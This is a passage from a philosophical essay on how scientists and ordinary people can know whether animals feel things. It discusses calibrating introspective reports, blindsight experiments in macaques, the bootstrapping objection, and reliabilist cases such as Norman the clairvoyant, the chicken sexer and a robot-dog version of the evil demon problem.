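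Gutfreund thinks no amount of research will settle the matter. He examines the macaque study in which monkeys behaved like people who saw things consciously in some trials and unconsciously in others. Each monkey had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before the target appeared, a square flashed on the opposite side for either 17 or 400 milliseconds. After a long flash, the monkeys found the target faster than with no flash, because they had learned that it would appear on the other side. After a short flash they were slower, because the square drew their attention to the wrong side. People showed the same pattern, and reported seeing the square when it helped them but not when it slowed them.

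Gutfreund calls it circular to draw conclusions about monkeys from these reports. The reports show that the test works in people, but applying it to monkeys requires assuming that an animal that responds as a person does also feels what a person feels, which is what the researchers wanted to find out. He adds that learning without awareness is "equally consistent" with the results.

The argument needs a further premise, that macaques resemble people in the relevant ways, but it is not circular if that premise has independent support, and the similarity of the two brains provides some. The results can be evidence of awareness even though they are consistent with both hypotheses, just as a pained face can be evidence of pain even though it is also consistent with sedation. The likelihood ratio is 1 only if the results are just as probable without awareness as with it. Gutfreund can guarantee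 this by supposing that macaques process the square exactly as people do, but without experience. No test could count against that supposition, whether it is made about macaques or about another person, so he needs a reason to take it more seriously for macaques. There are better reasons to do so for bees, whose brains are much less like ours.

According to LeDoux, the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins argues that making animal welfare depend on proof of consciousness hinders welfare, because the proof is so hard to obtain. One can accept this and still think that animals are conscious.

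### Who checks the reports?

Verbal reports are signs too, and they can be wrong. One person may report a "brief glimpse" where another, having the same experience, reports "no experience", and people also make mistakes about what they experience. If LeDoux judges all other signs by verbal report, the reliability of his judgments depends on how reliable those reports are.

According to a traditional view, scientific evidence can come only from methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. This seems to exclude introspection, since only you can introspect your own mind, yet psychologists rely on their subjects' introspective reports all the time. Goldman (1997) defends this practice in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*. He rejects both the requirement that methods be public and the weaker requirement that someone must have publicly validated their reliability.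 *Scientific Methods Must Be Public* argues that private methods are scientifically illegitimate.

One compromise is to call the data public, because anyone can hear the subject's words or record which button she presses, but this doesn't settle whether the words are accurate. A thermometer's reading is also public, and someone still had to find out whether it showed the temperature.

In later work, Goldman asked whether anyone could validate people's reports of their experiences. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a pattern of brain activity that occurs whenever people say they see a light. She can't use it to confirm what they say, because her only reason to connect the pattern with seeing is that they said so. Goldman suspected that scientists trust their subjects' reports because they trust their own introspection, which nobody can validate independently. He did not think this made their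 conclusions unjustified.

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine is more pessimistic. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, calls her reasoning the arbitrariness argument:

1. To calibrate a method, scientists must compare it with another valid method of detecting the same thing.
2. Introspective report is the only valid method of detecting consciousness.

Therefore scientists cannot calibrate introspective reports, and any preference for one way of collecting them over another is arbitrary.

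The argument matters in practice. In a typical experiment, a square or a diamond flashes on a screen, followed by an image that masks it. The subject says which shape it was, then presses a button for "seen" or "guessed". Two experimenters who word the buttons differently may get different results, and on Irvine's view nothing shows which is right. She adds that scientists trust reports when they match other evidence and ignore them when they don't. If so, it's hard to see what the reports contribute.

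### Thermoscopes and blindsight

Michel answers that scientists can calibrate a method against another that they know to be inaccurate. His example is the thermoscope, a forerunner of the thermometer that showed which of two things was hotter but had no numerical scale. Early investigators checked thermoscopes against their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew that these sensations sometimes misled them but had no reason to think that this usually happened. Agreement with the sensations in ordinary cases therefore made a thermoscope a little more credible.

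The investigators then found cases where the sensations failed. If you keep one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, it feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. The water can't be both, because a thing can't be in incompatible states at once, an assumption Michel calls the principle of single value. The thermoscope gives one reading for the water, so it was as good as sensation where sensation was trustworthy and better where it wasn't.

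In the science of consciousness, the rough first method is to measure how well people tell stimuli apart. Researchers summarise this in a number called *d′* ("d-prime"), which rises with the hit rate and falls with the false-alarm rate. Michel supports the method with the principle that the better you see something, the more likely you are to be conscious of it. Suppose a large picture of a squirrel appears on a blank screen for three seconds at a time, and you press a button whenever you see it. Your success is a good indication that you are conscious of the squirrel, and a much better one than how often you blink. If a way of collecting reports agrees with *d′* in easy cases like this, that is some reason to trust that way of collecting them.

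Blindsight plays the same role here as the lukewarm water. People with blindsight tell stimuli apart better than chance, but say that they see nothing. Michel's other principle, that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something, gives us a reason to believe them, and so to think that *d′* is misleading in this case. If a way of collecting reports agrees with *d′* where *d′* is trustworthy and does better in blindsight, preferring it is not arbitrary. Michel claims only that this kind of calibration is possible and under way.

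Researchers can also calibrate a method by working out what its results would look like if a particular error affected them. Some researchers, for example, ask people to bet on their answers instead of rating their experience. Fleming and Dolan (2010), whose experiment Michel describes, showed people strings of letters, asked whether each was a word, and let them bet £5 or 50p on their answer. Someone who dislikes losing money might bet low even after seeing the word quite well. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal bettor and a loss-averse one would bet at each level of accuracy, and found that the real bets resembled those of the loss-averse bettor. Other researchers then designed versions in which nobody can lose money.

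Betting doesn't require language, so a similar method can work with animals. In a 2019 study, rats judged the tilt of a striped pattern, then either started the next trial or waited for a sugar pellet that came only if they had been right. A rat that gives up quickly is presumably unsure. But Michel allows that a poker player might monitor her own uncertainty and act on it without consciously thinking of herself as uncertain. The rat's waiting is a sign of confidence, but the evidence linking confidence to experience comes from people.

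### Mckilliam's objection and his alternative

In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, Mckilliam (2025) agrees with Michel that calibration is possible but thinks Michel's argument leaves two worries unanswered.

One difficulty is that we believe seeing well goes with being conscious only because we have noticed this in ourselves by introspection, so it is unclear how *d′* could ever correct introspection. The water example doesn't help, because there one sensation contradicts another, and we would know something was wrong even without a thermoscope. People with blindsight don't contradict themselves, since they consistently say that they see nothing. Nor can we apply the principle of single value to reports from different trials or different people, because the experiences may really differ.

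The other worry is that siding with the reports is still arbitrary. If two equally trustworthy friends disagree about whether it is raining, and you have nothing else to go on, you should suspend judgment. Michel sides with the patient's report against *d′*, but the philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that people with blindsight have poor conscious vision that they fail to acknowledge. Nobody believes the reports of people with Anton syndrome, who have lost much or all of their sight through brain damage but deny it and describe surroundings they can't see.

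Mckilliam proposes using inference to the best explanation repeatedly. Suppose you put one hand into two buckets in turn, and the second feels much warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The buckets could differ in temperature, so your two sensations don't contradict each other. But sensations and thermometers agree so often that they almost certainly respond to the same thing. If you can find nothing wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation is that your sensation was wrong. We can therefore use the thermometer to correct sensation, even though we first trusted it because it agreed with sensation.

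For consciousness, the method starts with people's reports. Researchers look for abilities and brain processes that accompany the reports so regularly that a common mechanism is the best explanation. They then use evidence of that mechanism to decide what to believe when a report conflicts with all the other evidence.

Mckilliam applies this to mental imagery. Some people say they have no visual experience when they imagine things. If you show a red grid to one of someone's eyes and a green grid to the other, they see the two alternately, and imagining the green one beforehand makes them more likely to see it first. Keogh and Pearson found in 2018 that for people who report no imagery, imagining a grid has little effect on which one they see first. These people also sweat less when they read frightening stories, though not when they look at frightening pictures, and their pupils don't respond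 to the brightness of things they imagine. But in another study, people who reported weak imagery showed the usual pattern when they rotated shapes in their minds.

If someone reports vivid images but shows none of these effects, and the experimenters can find no fault in the tests, the best explanation may be that she is wrong about her own experience. It is harder to explain someone who reports no images but shows all the effects. Either she is mistaken or her imagery is unconscious. Mckilliam argues that the second hypothesis predicts a distinct group of people, with further differences in their minds and brains, and that researchers can look for them.

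This answers both worries about as well as anyone could expect, if we accept his starting point that experience is systematically related to what the brain does. The method also begins with reports. We can use it to find out whether a macaque has the mechanism that goes with reported experience in people, but a bee might feel something through a quite different mechanism.

### Monkeys that touch a light and call it a blank

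Experiments with a monkey called Helen contributed a good deal to the study of blindsight. In the 1960s Lawrence Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes, after which she appeared completely blind. Nicholas Humphrey, then his doctoral student, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that he sat and played with her, offering treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around a complicated arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts.

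Nobody could ask Helen whether she saw the peanuts. According to *A little history goes a long way*, Weiskrantz gave human patients "commentary keys", which they pressed after guessing about a stimulus to indicate whether they had seen it. To find out whether a monkey's residual vision is like the patients', researchers need an equivalent of these keys for an animal that can't follow spoken instructions.

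Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig devised such a test in the 1990s. They worked with macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain, which damages vision in half of the visual field. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson 2010) describes the two tasks. In the first, the monkey pressed a square in the middle of a touch screen, a light flashed briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward for touching the place where it had appeared. The monkeys were right more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the light fell in the damaged field.

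The second task included blank trials, in which no light appeared and the correct response was to touch a large white square on the undamaged side. Normal monkeys touched the lights when they appeared and the white square on blank trials. In *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* (1997), Cowey and Stoerig reported that all three damaged monkeys responded to a light in the damaged field as if the trial were blank, although the light was bright enough for them to detect. In another test, lights appeared in pairs. When one fell in the damaged field, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if only the other had appeared.

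Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected in 2006 that a monkey might consciously see a light in the first task but fail to notice a similar light in the second. The second task has a more complicated rule (touch the light, or the white square if there is no light), which takes up more working memory. People concentrating on a demanding task often miss things at the edge of their attention. In the earliest version, lights also appeared less often on the damaged side, which could have drawn the monkeys' attention away from it, though Cowey and Stoerig later made the lights equally frequent on both sides.

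Allen-Hermanson accepts that the two tasks don't prove blindsight, but he thinks it remains the best explanation, since the primary visual cortex is an unlikely place for damage to cause a problem with working memory. He also finds the result puzzling, because a monkey with blindsight could have touched the light in the second task too and earned a reward. People with blindsight often don't use it spontaneously either, and experimenters have to coax them into guessing. He recommends having the monkey make both responses to the same light, as human patients do.

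Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, met part of the objection by using identical stimuli in both tasks. Their two monkeys answered with eye movements, choosing where a target was in one task and whether there was one in the other. The researchers used a measure of detection that does not depend on how ready an animal is to answer "yes". In the damaged field, the monkeys were significantly better at locating targets than at detecting them. This gap did not appear with barely visible targets in the normal field, so a weak signal alone doesn't produce it. That result is relevant to Michel's complaint that researchers confuse signal strength with consciousness. The two tasks still made different demands on the monkeys, so Mole and Kelly could say that these demands matter more when part of the visual field is damaged.

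### Does the white square calibrate anything?

The white square is a sign that needs no speech, and evidence connects it with experience. In people, damage to this region removes the visual experience they report but leaves some ability to locate things. Macaques with damage to the corresponding region can still locate lights, but they choose the white square, which means "nothing there". Macaques and people inherited this part of the brain from a common ancestor, so the monkey's response and the patient's report probably have something in common.

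The white square distinguishes a light that the monkey sees normally from one that it can only locate. If we already think that macaques have visual experience, this is good evidence about which lights they experience, but it is much weaker evidence that they have visual experience at all. Even in a macaque without experience, the same damage might remove information from the system that answers "light or no light" while leaving enough for reaching. *Protocol for making an animal model of "blindsight" in macaque monkeys*, a laboratory guide, states that without verbal reports researchers can assess animals' awareness only indirectly.

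The method is harder to extend to invertebrates. A biologist could train bees to choose which of two places holds a faint pattern and, in another task, to report whether a pattern is present. She might find conditions in which they do much better at the first task. But a bee has no primary visual cortex, so she couldn't say that people with the same brain damage report seeing nothing under those conditions. The difference in performance might show only that the two tasks use different parts of the bee's brain.

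Researchers could test signs in stages, as scientists did with thermometers. Mercury freezes, so scientists had to measure lower temperatures with other instruments, which they could check against mercury thermometers in the range where both worked. Researchers could check a sign in macaques against people, then another sign in rats or crows against macaques, and so on. Each stage needs some animals in which both the old sign and the new one work. Errors also accumulate across stages. If each of four independent stages has a probability of 0.9 of preserving the link with experience, the probability that all four do is about 0.66. With a probability of 0.7 at each stage, it is 0.24.

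There may be no overlap between bees and the animals in which researchers have checked any sign of feeling. The masking experiments that Birch proposes could provide that overlap, if the same cluster of abilities disappears under masking in people, macaques and bees. Even then, masking might merely weaken the signal. LeDoux considers arguments about animals outside our own line of descent tenuous at best, because behaviour is all we have to compare. His view may be too strong if researchers find such a pattern, but so far nobody has calibrated a sign of feeling for bees even as well as the white square for macaques.

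### The bootstrapping objection

If we can't step outside all our signs, we have to check some against others, and this can look like letting them certify themselves. Jonathan Vogel raised the difficulty as an objection to reliabilism in 2000. He imagined Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows, although she has never checked it and knows nothing about how reliable it is. The gauge is in fact reliable. One morning she reasons as follows:

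1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.

Every day for a month, a driver reads her fuel gauge, forms a belief about how full the tank is, and infers that the gauge was right. She then concludes that the gauge is reliable. She knows what the gauge reads by looking at it. According to the reliabilist, she also knows how full the tank is, because the gauge is reliable and she doesn't need to know that it is. It follows that the gauge was right each time, and a month of successes seems to support her conclusion, even though she has never looked in the tank.

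Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory, reliabilist or not, that lets us gain knowledge from a source before we know the source is reliable. Rejecting all such theories has a serious drawback, because we would then have to know that our senses are reliable before we could learn anything from them.

Like the woman who tested her own colour vision with a thousand cards, Roxanne would have got the same result however unreliable her gauge was. By the tracking condition, she does not know that the gauge is reliable, because she would have believed it was even if it wasn't. Process reliabilists have more trouble explaining what went wrong, since each of her steps seems reliable.

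Comparing two fallible signs can test them, because they can disagree. If Roxanne had a second gauge with its own sensor, a month of matching readings would be evidence that both worked. Sensations of heat could have failed to match thermoscopes, and people who report no imagery could have shown the usual effects in the experiment with the two grids.

With three signs, we can even estimate their accuracy without knowing which cases are which, as statisticians do for medical tests when no test is perfect. Suppose, with invented figures, that three equally accurate signs are independent of one another once we know whether a creature has a certain property. Any one of them appears in 55 per cent of the creatures, any two appear together in 42.5 per cent, and all three in 36.85 per cent. If *p* is the share of creatures with the property, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

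*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f* = 0.55

*ph*² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = 0.425

*ph*³ + (1 − *p*)*f*³ = 0.3685

In the solution, half the creatures have the property, the hit rate is 0.9, and the false-alarm rate is 0.2. Finding these values did not require examining the property itself.

However, the equations have another solution, with *h* and *f* exchanged, so the figures don't show whether the signs mark the presence of the property or its absence. They also don't show what the property is. It could be felt pain or an unfelt weighing of harm, which would explain all the hermit crabs' markers equally well.

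So agreement between signs can support their accuracy without facing the bootstrapping objection, but it can't show that they detect feeling. For that we need cases where someone has access to both the sign and the feeling. Each of us has such access in our own case, and people who report their experiences appear to have it too. Someone who doubts that anyone else has experiences won't accept those reports, but those who accept them, as LeDoux does, can use them as a starting point. Their remaining doubts are about how far the human results apply to animals.

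### Being reliable and having been shown to be reliable

A sign can be reliable before anyone has shown that it is, so a vet could know that certain cats were in pain before the face scale existed. Likewise, a beekeeper who believes that a bee is in pain could know it, if bees feel pain and her way of telling is reliable.

A scientific claim about what an animal feels needs evidence that the sign it relies on is reliable. A biologist who publishes the claim that bees feel pain, on the grounds that they will put up with heat to get more sugar, is asking readers to rely on that sign too. She may have a reliable way of judging bees, but her readers don't share it and have only the evidence in her paper. Another biologist could write an equally confident paper based on a worthless sign, and without evidence about which sign is reliable, readers couldn't tell the two apart.

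This need not conflict with Goldman's claim that a method can provide scientific evidence without anyone having publicly validated it. He was defending introspection, and there may be no more basic method to check it against. If every method had to be validated by another first, science could not start. But we take a trade-off between heat and sugar as a sign of bees' feelings because of what we know about people and other animals. It is therefore not a basic source of evidence, and anyone who relies on it can reasonably be asked what connects those cases with bees.

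The connection between the sign and the feeling need not be certain, and nobody needs to observe the feeling. For macaques, researchers can cite the shared visual cortex, the matching effects of damage and the responses to the white square. This is reasonable evidence, though it better supports claims about what macaques experience than the claim that they experience anything. No one yet has comparable evidence for bees. A biologist who states in print that bees feel pain is therefore claiming more than she can support, even if she is right and her sign is reliable.

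## Knowing without being able to give reasons

A sheep farmer says that one ewe in her flock is in distress. When a neighbour asks how she can tell, she says that it just looks wrong. Suppose that sheep can feel distress, and that nine out of ten of the sheep she picks out are distressed. She isn't publishing a claim about sheep, so she doesn't have to provide the evidence that a biologist would. But does she know that this ewe is distressed?

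Internalists say she knows only if she can find, on reflection, a good reason for her belief. Externalists say she may know without having one. On Goldman's process reliabilism, for instance, her belief is justified because she is usually right. The two sides have argued largely about three characters: a clairvoyant, a worker who sorts chicks, and an expert on pottery. Each has a counterpart on the farm, though the philosophers who discuss them weren't thinking about animals' feelings.

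### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour invented a character called Norman in 1980 to show that reliability is not enough for justification. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or for or against having the power himself. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. The belief simply occurs to him, without any vision of the President. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

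Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, describes three cases that lead up to Norman's. Samantha trusts her clairvoyance about where the President is despite strong evidence that he is elsewhere. Casper trusts his power although he has tested it many times and never confirmed it. Maud trusts hers although her friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such a power. All three are reliable and right, but they seem unreasonable. A reliabilist can exclude them by requiring that a person have no good reason to doubt the belief or the method. Norman meets this requirement, yet BonJour thinks he knows no more than they do. People who knew about Norman's gift could use him as an instrument, like Armstrong's thermometer, but Norman can't use himself in this way. BonJour also imagines that Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the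 Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on this belief or his clairvoyant one, he would be wise to choose the belief about the Attorney General.

The farmer is better placed than Norman because she can see the ewe and has learned over the years how her judgments turn out. When she picks out a sheep, she usually finds a rotten foot or a stuck lamb, and the sheep recovers after treatment. She can't say what she notices, but she can say that she is usually right, and an internalist can accept that as a reason. Norman's real counterpart is a new farmhand who picks out the right sheep on his first morning by a knack he has never tested. He would be rash to pay for a vet on that basis.

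Robert Fogelin objected that we all rely on a source of belief that we have never examined. You can tell without looking whether your legs are slightly apart. Most people have never heard of the sense responsible, and some believe that there are only five senses, which rules it out, but nobody would call them irrational for believing that their legs are apart. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, also argues that BonJour has a questionable idea of what makes a believer responsible. But Fogelin's example supports the farmer's case more than the farmhand's, because we check our beliefs about our limbs whenever we stand up and would soon notice if they were often wrong.

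### The chicken sexer

Hatcheries want to separate day-old chicks by sex. Expert chicken sexers can sort about a thousand an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. In the version philosophers tell, a chicken sexer has no idea how he does it. Externalists treat him as an everyday example of someone who knows without having reasons.

The chicken sexer is a weaker example than he seems, because he knows his success rate. If he were no good, the hatchery would have dismissed him. Like the farmer, he has no reason based on how the chick looks, but he has one based on his record. To test externalism, we have to imagine a chicken sexer who has forgotten his training and results but kept his skill. An externalist can say that he still knows which chicks are female, whereas an internalist should say that he is only guessing well, because he has no reason to trust his guesses until someone tells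 him how good he is.

Real chicken sexers are also less mysterious. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar told novices where on the chick to look and what shape to look for. The novices' accuracy on a set of difficult photographs rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent, about the same as experts' accuracy on those pictures. Someone who can't say how she tells the chicks apart may be using features that nobody has described yet. A list of features might help the farmer teach her apprentice, but she was already reliable without it.

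### Brandom's pottery expert

Robert Brandom described an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery fragments by looking at them, though she can't point to any feature that distinguishes them. She finds herself believing that a fragment is Toltec, but she distrusts such beliefs and never reports one until she has examined the fragment under a microscope and analysed it chemically. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thought they could reasonably say that she knew a fragment was Toltec before she tested it.

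The case is meant to show that someone can know something without claiming to be reliable about it. Brandom also thought such cases must be exceptions. The colleagues who credit the expert with knowledge can defend their reliance on her, and he thought that a community where nobody could give reasons for anything would have no beliefs at all.

Suppose that a lecturer convinces the farmer that farmers are bad at judging sheep. She still finds herself believing that certain ewes are distressed, but she now calls the vet every time, who keeps finding that she was right. The vet might well say that she knew all along, while BonJour would say that she is like Maud. Our verdict should depend on whether the lecturer gave her good reason to doubt herself. If he cited careful studies of farmers like her, she should not have held on to her beliefs before the vet came, however accurate they were. If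 he was repeating a prejudice, she had less reason to give them up.

In 1979 Goldman tried to explain in reliabilist terms how a reason for doubt can undermine a belief. Roughly, a belief is not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to drop it. BonJour objected with the example of Cecil, a historian who answers a question correctly by ordinary research. Cecil also owns a crystal ball that is generally right about such questions but would have been wrong about this one. On Goldman's condition, Cecil's research doesn't justify his answer, because consulting the ball would have led him to drop it. That seems wrong, and reliabilists still disagree about how to improve the condition.

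### Approved and disapproved methods

Goldman agreed that Norman's belief seems unjustified, and in 1992 he tried to explain why without giving up reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that people judge beliefs in two stages. They first form opinions about which methods are reliable and build lists of approved and disapproved methods. They then judge a particular belief by comparing its method with the lists. Most people approve of seeing and remembering, and disapprove of guesswork and wishful thinking. Clairvoyance sounds like extrasensory perception, which many people disapprove of, so they judge Norman's belief unjustified even after BonJour has told them that Norman's power never fails.

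Jennifer Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, finds this incomplete. She considers Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly put a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He accepts them without ever checking a thermometer. Nobody has a disapproved method much like this one, so Nagel wonders why people firmly deny that he knows the temperature, instead of having no opinion. Her explanation is that Truetemp is not reliable after all. The device is accurate, but he also has to accept the thoughts it gives him, and accepting odd thoughts without question is a bad way to form beliefs. It works for him only because the surgeon happened to supply true ones. This suggests a real difference between the farmer and the farmhand, because she would have stopped trusting her impressions of sheep if they had kept turning out wrong, while he would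 have trusted his on the first morning whatever they were.

Jack Lyons keeps the requirement of reliability and adds another. A belief that a person does not infer from other beliefs must come from what he calls a primal system. The person can't find by introspection any reasoning behind such a system's results, and the system developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Perception qualifies, but Norman's power does not if, as Lyons suggests we imagine, he acquired it suddenly, from radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank.

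The farmer can't trace any reasoning behind her judgments, and she learned to make them through years of experience. If she reads sheep with much the same system she uses to read people, innate constraints presumably helped to shape that system too. She therefore seems to meet Lyons's requirement. But someone with a natural and well-developed habit of seeing human feelings in animals that don't have them would meet it too. Lyons's requirement excludes freakish powers, but only the requirement of reliability can exclude that habit.

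### Which list for reading animals?

People disagree about whether reading an animal's feelings from its behaviour belongs on the list of approved methods. Psychologists have long warned students against anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to animals, often citing Morgan's canon and Clever Hans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1992 book by J. S. Kennedy in connection with the worry that explaining animals' behaviour by their beliefs and desires is not scientifically respectable. Most farmers and pet owners would approve the method without hesitation.

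On one version of Goldman's proposal, a speaker who says "the farmer is justified" speaks truly if the farmer's method is on that speaker's list of approved methods. Her neighbour could then truly say that she is justified while a strict behaviourist truly denied it. This is hard to believe, because they seem to be disagreeing about how well people can read sheep, which they should investigate by checking how often such readings have been right.

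The record is mixed. In 1946 the psychologist Donald Hebb described a two-year attempt to study the temperaments of laboratory chimpanzees without using words for emotions. The observers recorded an almost endless series of separate acts and could find no order in them. When they described the animals in terms of emotions and attitudes, a newcomer could learn how to handle each one safely. But in a 2009 experiment, Alexandra Horowitz had owners forbid their dogs a treat and leave the room, and she sometimes misled the owners about whether the dog had eaten it. Dogs looked "guilty" when their owners scolded them, whether or not the dogs had disobeyed.

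Hebb's result shows that describing animals in terms of emotions helps predict what they will do, but not that they feel those emotions. Horowitz's result shows that owners misread guilt, a complicated emotion, in their dogs, but it isn't evidence against reading pain or fear. So "reading animals' feelings" is too broad to go on either list. Reading distress in a familiar mammal has a fair claim to approval, but reading guilt in a dog does not. Nobody has a record of how often people read bees' feelings correctly, so that belongs on neither list yet.

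### The owner of a robot dog

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes an objection to reliabilism about justification that Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised in 1983. Someone deceived by a demon has the same experiences as we do and reasons just as carefully, but her beliefs about the world around her are false. She seems as justified as we are, though her methods are unreliable.

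The example can be changed to use animals instead of a demon. Imagine a world like ours except that every dog is a robot that feels nothing, and nobody has ever found this out. An owner there sees her dog whimper and hold up a paw, and believes it is in pain. An owner in our world has the same experience and forms the same belief.

1. The owner in our world is justified in believing that her dog is in pain.
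2. Both owners have the same evidence and respond to it in the same way.
3. People who have the same evidence and respond to it in the same way are equally justified.

Therefore the owner of the robot dog is justified too.

The owner doesn't know that her dog is in pain, since it isn't. The dispute is about whether her belief is justified, and here reliabilism seems to go wrong, because in her world every belief that a dog is in pain is false. But she is wrong only about dogs, whereas the demon's victim is wrong about nearly everything. The people in her world have feelings, so her process may be reliable enough if we describe it as reading feelings from behaviour in general. The objection works only if we describe it as reading feelings in dogs, so the generality problem arises here too.

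Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows conflicts with the second premise, since it implies that a demon's victim has much less evidence than we do. This reply is less convincing with dogs. The robot's owner knows that it is whimpering and holding up its paw, just as the dog's owner knows this about her dog. Unless the dog's owner can simply see that her dog is in pain, the two owners base their beliefs on the same evidence. Even if their evidence differs, the robot's owner might be justified by hers. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) defends the idea that radically different things can justify beliefs as evidence does.

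Lyons (2012), in *Should Reliabilists Be Worried About Demon Worlds?*, rejects the conclusion instead. He thinks a victim's perceptual beliefs are not justified, although some of her other beliefs are. If the robot's owner sees her dog as in pain without inferring it, her belief is presumably unjustified too, even if she then reasons well about whether to call a vet.

Other reliabilists accept the conclusion and measure reliability outside the owner's world. Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña allow us to measure it in our world. Goldman once proposed measuring it in "normal worlds", which are as we generally believe ours to be. He later proposed the lists, which make the verdict depend on what the person judging approves of. The table shows whether the robot's owner is justified on each proposal, and how the answer would change if the dogs in our world turned out to feel nothing.

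| How we judge reliability | If our dogs feel pain | If our dogs feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the owner's own world | Not justified | Not justified |
| In our world | Justified | Not justified |
| In the world as we believe it to be | Justified | Justified |
| By the lists of someone who approves of reading dogs | Justified | Justified |

In the second row, whether a stranger in another world is justified depends on what our dogs feel, which is odd. The last two rows avoid this, but only by counting people as justified when they use a method that has never been right about any dog anywhere.

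Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that reliabilists can count a victim's beliefs as justified without changing their theory. On this kind of reply, reliability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops, and the robot's owner has a method that would work among real dogs. *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon* critically examines the reply. One difficulty is that almost any method would work in suitable surroundings. Someone who believes that his thermostat is sad would be reliable in a world of sad thermostats. Defenders of the reply therefore have to specify which surroundings count, since the owner's own surroundings contain no real dogs.

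Goldman's 1988 distinction between strong and weak justification fits the robot's owner best. Strong justification requires a reliable method. A belief is weakly justified if its method is unreliable but the person doesn't think so and can't find out. The owner has done nothing wrong, and she would be callous to ignore the whimpering, but her way of telling when dogs are in pain is unreliable.

### Whether animals know things

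If knowledge required being able to give reasons, sheep, sheepdogs and toddlers would know nothing. Many philosophers count this against internalism. Hilary Kornblith goes further and treats knowledge as a natural phenomenon that scientists already study in animals. Fenton (2012), in *Re-Conceiving Nonhuman Animal Knowledge Through Contemporary Primate Cognitive Studies*, notes that Kornblith draws on Carolyn Ristau's research on piping plovers. When an intruder approaches a plover nest, a parent may lead it away by dragging a wing as if it were broken. If the intruder doesn't follow, the bird may come back and try again.

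Kornblith argues that we can't explain such behaviour without crediting the bird with beliefs and desires. He also argues that we can't explain why plovers have the capacity for such beliefs unless the capacity is reliable, since birds that kept misjudging intruders would have raised fewer chicks. On his view, a true belief that comes from a reliable capacity of this kind is knowledge, whether a bird or a person has it.

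Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge is, roughly, true belief that comes from a reliable ability. Reflective knowledge also requires some understanding of where the belief came from and why that source is reliable. Despite the name, people have animal knowledge too. The farmhand has it if his knack is reliable, while the farmer, who knows her own record, has at least some reflective knowledge. This distinction seems to describe the two better than arguing about which of them "really" knows. Kornblith doubts that reflection deserves a special grade, because reflection can itself be unreliable.

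Fenton thinks a purely reliabilist account makes animals look too passive, and argues that chimpanzees gather evidence. One of his examples is Loulis, a young chimpanzee who lived with four others who had learned American Sign Language. For five years the staff used only seven signs in front of him. He acquired 51 signs over 73 months, apparently from his companions.

Donald Davidson denied that animals without language have any beliefs, which would mean that they know nothing either. His main argument had two steps:

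1. To have a belief, one must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, one must have language.

Davidson supported the first step with the example of surprise. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find that there isn't, you are surprised, and he took surprise to involve realising that your belief was false. For the second step, he suggested that we grasp the difference between true and false beliefs only by comparing our own with other people's, and that this requires language.

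Peter Carruthers answers that surprise requires only a mechanism that detects a conflict between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket". The mechanism can widen the eyes and direct attention to the empty pocket without representing either as a belief. This seems right, since a dog that finds its bowl empty can look for the food without thinking about its own mistake.

Davidson also argued that we can't say exactly what an animal believes. If a dog barks up a tree after a cat, does it believe that the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry thing is in the tallest object in the yard? Armstrong replied that we usually mean to say only what the belief is about, not how the dog thinks of it. The farmer does the same when she says her dog knows where the ewe is.

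Davidson granted that we often have no better way to explain what animals do than by crediting them with beliefs. But he pointed out that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might wrongly explain a missile's behaviour in the same way, by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Reliabilists need to say how a plover differs from a missile, and Dretske's account suggests an answer. He required the mechanism behind a belief to be sensitive to feedback showing that the belief is inaccurate. A simple missile corrects its course, but it doesn't learn from having chased the wrong source of heat.

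### Why knowledge does not show consciousness

Kornblith's account does not itself require a bird to feel anything to know where an intruder is. It requires the bird's belief to be true and reliably produced, and neither condition refers to experience. The account would imply that the bird is conscious only if having a belief requires consciousness.

Blindsight suggests that a state can guide action accurately without being conscious. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys could reliably touch lights that they otherwise treated as blanks. If the state that guided a monkey's hand counts as a belief, the monkey may have known where the light was by a reliabilist standard, though it probably had no visual experience of it. Fenton finds that chimpanzees gather and use evidence, but he says this does not imply phenomenal consciousness.

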